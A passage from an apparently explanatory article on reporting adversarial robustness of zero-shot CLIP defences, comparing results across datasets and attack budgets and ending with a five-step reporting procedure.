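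Later papers test such defences on about 15 datasets and report the average. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) uses AutoAttack at 1/255 on 15 datasets. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses 20 steps of PGD at 1/255 on ImageNet and 14 other datasets, and also tests larger budgets. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses a ten-step attack at 1/255 on 16 datasets, with stronger attacks at 4/255. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) uses the same attack budget with every baseline, citing fairness. Sharing a budget makes the comparison between defences fairer, but it doesn't make the datasets equally hard.

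Using the same ε across datasets is easier to justify for CLIP than for separate networks, because CLIP resizes every image to the same dimensions. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) still reports accuracies for TeCoA, under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255, that range from 1.32% to 66.08% across 16 datasets. The average is 26.55%, and few of the datasets are near it.

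In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compare seven defences on 16 datasets at four budgets. The table shows average robust accuracy. TRAG is their own method.

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.43% | 26.33% | 18.87% | 13.95% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.72% | 31.99% | 22.63% | 17.59% |
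| FARE | 38.66% | 29.34% | 22.80% | 17.88% |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.66% | 29.32% | 23.16% | 18.71% |
| QT-AFT | 39.55% | 29.86% | 23.40% | 18.66% |
| AGFT | 43.18% | 33.60% | 26.55% | 21.41% |
| TRAG | 44.39% | 35.09% | 28.12% | 22.18% |

TGA-ZSR rises from last place at 1/255 to third at 4/255, while PMG-AFT drops from third to sixth. TRAG and AGFT stay first and second throughout, so the main result doesn't depend on the budget. Cui and colleagues trained a new model for each budget, so the columns don't show how a single model's robustness changes as the budget grows.

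The average also gives some datasets more influence than others. At ε = 2/255, the seven defences score between 2.0% and 4.8% on a dataset of aircraft models, so that dataset can move the average by at most 0.2 points. On ImageNet, their scores range from 23.3% to 41.5%, which can move the average by more than a point. A dataset has little influence when every defence scores close to zero on it, and which datasets those are depends on ε.

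ImageNet is a special case because the defences were trained on it. Excluding it cuts TRAG's lead over AGFT at 2/255 by more than a third, from 1.5 points to 1.0. FARE and TGA-ZSR are almost tied when ImageNet is included, but FARE leads by a point when it is excluded. TRAG's results on individual datasets are more informative than its average. It has the highest robust accuracy on 12 of the 16 datasets.

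Accuracy under attack may also be low mainly because the model was inaccurate without the attack. At 2/255, TRAG scores 19.9% on photographs of food and 11.2% on satellite images, but without an attack it scores 62.8% on the food and only 22.8% on the satellite images. It therefore keeps about a third of its correct answers on food and about half on satellite images. Which dataset ranks higher depends on whether the comparison uses accuracy under attack or the share of correct answers kept.

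Some averages combine different kinds of score. Schlarmann and colleagues used the defended encoders in OpenFlamingo, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, and averaged captioning scores with question-answering scores. When both encoders had a training budget of 2/255, FARE averaged 19.7 and TeCoA about 18 at a test budget of 2/255, but at 4/255 FARE averaged 11.9 and TeCoA 13.3. FARE led on all four tasks at the smaller test budget and trailed on all four at the larger one, so the averaging didn't cause the reversal. With a training budget of 4/255, FARE had the higher average at both test budgets.

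Papers that compare against the same defence may have trained it differently. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA was trained for ten epochs against two steps of PGD at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues found that ten steps, two epochs and a different optimiser worked better, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopts those settings. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) instead follows TeCoA's original optimiser and schedule. A new defence may beat TeCoA by more in one paper than in another because the TeCoA models differ.

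### A procedure for reporting

The following steps would remove most of these problems, though each leaves something unresolved.

1. State the norm, the budget, the attacker's access and the reason for choosing ε. Test on the whole test set or a random sample, and give accuracy without an attack. Readers can then avoid comparing a white-box score with a black-box one, or a hand-picked set of images with a random one. A stated reason may still be a poor one, and "earlier papers used it" justifies a comparison with those papers but nothing more.

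2. Run the attack to convergence and check the result with an attack of a different design, since doubling the number of steps can fail to reveal a stalled search. This step removes the advantage of models that are merely slow or awkward to attack. The attacks may still miss more errors on one model than on another.

3. Plot the full curve from a budget of zero to the point where accuracy reaches zero, and mark the training budget on it. Nobody can then win by picking a favourable ε. If one curve is higher at every plausible budget, the ranking doesn't depend on ε at all. If the curves cross, someone still has to decide which budgets matter. Curves also take much more computation, unless the attack is one like FAB.

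4. When comparing datasets, express the budgets in several units, such as change per pixel value, ℓ2 length and share of half the class separation, and add human thresholds where they exist. For ℓ1, also give the largest change allowed to a single value. A ranking that holds in all of these units can't be a product of the choice among them. When the units disagree, no calculation can settle which is right, and differences in training data, number of classes and network design remain in any case.

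5. Report each dataset separately, and don't average scores from unlike budgets or different kinds of score. If an average is useful, use the same budget for every model on a given dataset, show how the result changes without the training dataset, and count the datasets on which each model wins. This prevents a gain on one dataset from hiding losses on others. The choice of datasets still affects the count, since closely related ones such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each get a full vote.
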